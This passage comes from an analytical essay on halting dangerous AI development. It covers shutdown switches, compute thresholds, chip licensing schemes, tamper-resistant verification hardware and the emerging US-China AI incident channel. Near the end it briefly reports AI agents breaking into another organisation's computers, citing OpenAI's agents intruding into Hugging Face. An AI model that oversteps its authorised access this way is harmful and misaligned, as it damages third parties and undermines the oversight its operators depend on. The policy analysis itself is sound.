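Barnett and Scher distinguish the Off Switch from the halt itself, a worldwide moratorium lasting until researchers were justifiably confident they could continue without catastrophe, which might take decades. They favour a halt because they think the present course will very likely lead to human extinction. But they argue that people who disagree should still want the world to be able to stop, since the monitoring this requires would also help against terrorism and other dangers.

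Governments that built an Off Switch in quiet years would have inspectors and procedures in place before an emergency, and they could build it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to plan American shelters in quiet years but build them in a crisis, when a rival would have the most reason to be alarmed.

Two months later, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) described the parts in detail and graded how ready each one was. Many of the basic parts face no technical obstacle. Governments could track shipments from chip manufacturers, inspect data centres regularly, and install monitoring or kill switches at the data centres. Location tracking and usage limits inside the chips received the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype exists.

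That grade seems to contradict the experts the Chinese regulator cited. This may be partly because a location check is fairly easy when the chip's owner cooperates. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Enforcing an international agreement is much harder, because the owner may be a government with good laboratories and years to tamper with the chip.

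In one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues describe, governments would halt production of new AI chips worldwide, which would not require any special chips. The factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rivals could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that they had shut down. Existing chips would keep running, so the plan would work better the sooner it began. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

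Other plans cover much more than hardware. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so a long halt might require governments to ban some lines of research, track leading researchers and monitor their computers. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand international authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after someone has built it would require much more intrusion, if it were possible at all.

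Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a narrower "Compute Pause Button", which would block only training runs above a set amount of computation. They compare it to taxation. Governments would set the rules, as in a tax code, enforce most of them in advance, as when employers withhold tax from wages, and then audit records to find violations that were missed.

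Regulators often discuss a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for a training run, and one of 10²⁰ calculations per second for a group of connected chips. A group running at that speed would reach the first threshold in about 28 hours. A group ten times slower would need less than 12 days, so somebody has to count the calculations a group performs over time as well as limit its size.

The threshold would also need regular revision. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given model each year, one that needed 10²⁵ calculations today would need an eighth of that in three years, well below the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation.

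### Who approves the licence?

Al Ramiah and colleagues include offline licensing among their mechanisms. A licensed chip performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops until it receives a new licence, which the issuer signs with a secret key. The issuer can therefore shut chips down by withholding new licences. The political effect depends on whose signatures the chip requires.

| Whose approval the chips need | Who can stop them | Main weakness |
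|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | The United States | Other countries have good reason to avoid the chips |
| Both the United States and China | Either government | One can stop the other's chips to extract a concession |
| Either the United States or China | Only both together | Either can carry on alone by signing its own licences |

China feared the first arrangement in 2025. The second makes a halt easy to start. If both countries depend on the same licences, a government that refuses to sign them also stops its own chips. This arrangement still favours the country that relies less on AI, because it loses less from a stoppage. The third prevents blackmail but cannot stop a government that breaks its promise.

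A third party might help. If a chip needed signatures from any two of Washington, Beijing and an international body to keep running, neither government acting alone could stop the other's chips or keep its own running. The international body would then decide every dispute between the two governments, so both would try to control it.

### Checking a chip without commanding it

Governments could avoid some of these problems if chips produced proof of what they had done and accepted no outside commands. Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" for this purpose in *Part III* of a series of reports for the British research agency ARIA. A small extra processor, sealed inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, would issue verifiable statements about what the chip has done or will do. It might certify that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without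 revealing the model. The processor could also enforce rules, so governments would have to agree on which of the two functions they wanted.

They would also have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A Chinese engineer examining an American design might miss a similarly subtle flaw. Engineers from both countries could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Commercial designs are a poor substitute, because chip companies often compromise on security as they hurry to beat competitors.

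If such close cooperation proved impossible, each bloc could make its own security processor to the same specification. Every instruction would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret flaw in one processor would therefore not be enough to permit a forbidden use. The design would protect less well against secret shutdown, because a hidden command that made one processor give the wrong output would still lock the device.

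Both processors would also sit inside an enclosure that both blocs had to trust, perhaps with one bloc's enclosure nested inside the other's. Engineers can check software and chip logic mathematically, but they have no comparable way to prove that a physical barrier will withstand every attack. Aarne and Petrie think these problems can be solved with enough time and effort, but nobody has yet shown that a finished device would satisfy two hostile intelligence services.

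Factories would need supervision too, since a government could tamper with chips during production. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly examining one in every thousand finished devices. If each device has that chance of selection and inspectors recognise any compromised device they examine, they will find at least one of *n* compromised devices with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 63 per cent for 1,000 compromised devices and more than 99 per cent for 5,000, but only 0.1 per cent for a single device, which may be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a large secret training project than at preventing theft.

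### Would a shared switch make restraint safer?

A government may want to slow down but fear that its rival will use the pause to pull ahead. If each government could see that the other's chips had stopped, both could keep an agreement to pause without having to trust each other. Shutdown controls might help even before anyone used them, because a government that knows the race can be stopped next year has less reason to sabotage its rival's data centres this year.

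A government could still cheat by hiding chips or buying them before the agreement took effect. Supporters can reply that it would gain only as much time as its rivals needed to notice and restart. This is a good answer if AI's advantages arrive gradually, but a weak one if a short lead could be decisive. Dismantled switches and idle data centres would also take time to bring back into use, so each government would want its own chips ready to resume quickly, which would make the pause more fragile.

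Inspectors who visit a data centre might learn secrets about its customers, its models or its military work. Chips that certified only the amount of computation would reveal much less, but they are the least developed part of the plan. Until they exist, inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use from outside the machine rooms. A register of every large site would also give saboteurs a list of targets, but it would add little to what a rival's spies can find out, because the addresses of large data centres are already known.

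Chinese officials have more reason than American ones to worry that a halt would preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the United States has enough chips for ten large training runs a year and China has enough for two. A ban on making new chips would keep the ratio at five to one. But a limit on the size of each run would hold back American developers, who are closest to it, and let Chinese developers catch up until they reached it too. Whether a shared shutdown control favours the leader therefore depends on what it restricts, and the Chinese government could reasonably accept a limit on the size of training runs but refuse a ban on new chips.

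Reber's warning about hackers applies to a shared switch as much as to an American one. A criminal or a hostile faction that seized it could stop the computers that hospitals and banks depend on, or threaten to. Barnett and Scher give the course they favour a medium risk of "lock-in", which includes a lasting authoritarian regime. Governments could reduce the danger by applying the switch only to the largest training sites and requiring several people in different countries to approve its use. They could also have staff on site carry out the shutdown. This would be slower and depend on the staff obeying, but an attacker could not do it remotely.

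A shutdown switch has some drawbacks even if it is never used. Its owners would have to pay for inspectors and security hardware, and a government that trusted the switch might permit experiments it would otherwise forbid, an effect known as risk compensation. Developers who expected a halt might also rush to finish their most ambitious training runs first. Clear limits agreed long in advance would reduce the temptation to rush, whereas a switch that governments could use at any moment might increase it.

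The simplest measures, tracking chip shipments and inspecting large data centres, have the strongest practical case. They would warn each government if the other breached the agreement, without giving either a way to interfere with the other's computers.

### Calls to slow down, and China's answer

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from within the AI industry, appeared in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November, he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, again published appeals for more caution.

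Leading Chinese specialists rejected the call to slow AI at a forum in Hong Kong that week, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered above all else and wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not powerful people with interests at stake.

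The Chinese specialists agreed with the Americans more than their rejection suggests. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI systems had already begun to help improve themselves. Gong proposed safety standards and mandatory incident reports, like those in civil aviation. Incident reporting would not slow China down or preserve an American lead, so it is a more promising starting point than a halt.

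### Washington and Beijing open a channel

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led talks on AI shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. At the end of the visit, the United States and China announced a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

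ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They match almost word for word, except that the White House called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese government called it AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

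The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not mention testing. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which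 incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human decision. According to Global Times, Xi called more generally for cooperation on AI safety and for lasting human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that officials had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their existing trade talks.

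Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thinks a likely incident is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

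A government that sent such an alert would be admitting that one of its companies had lost control of a system, and might reveal something about how the system worked. It would have the most reason to stay silent during a confrontation, when the other side would most need to know that the intrusion was not an attack. Requiring an alert within a day, before investigators had established who was at fault, would make the admission easier because sending one would no longer imply guilt.
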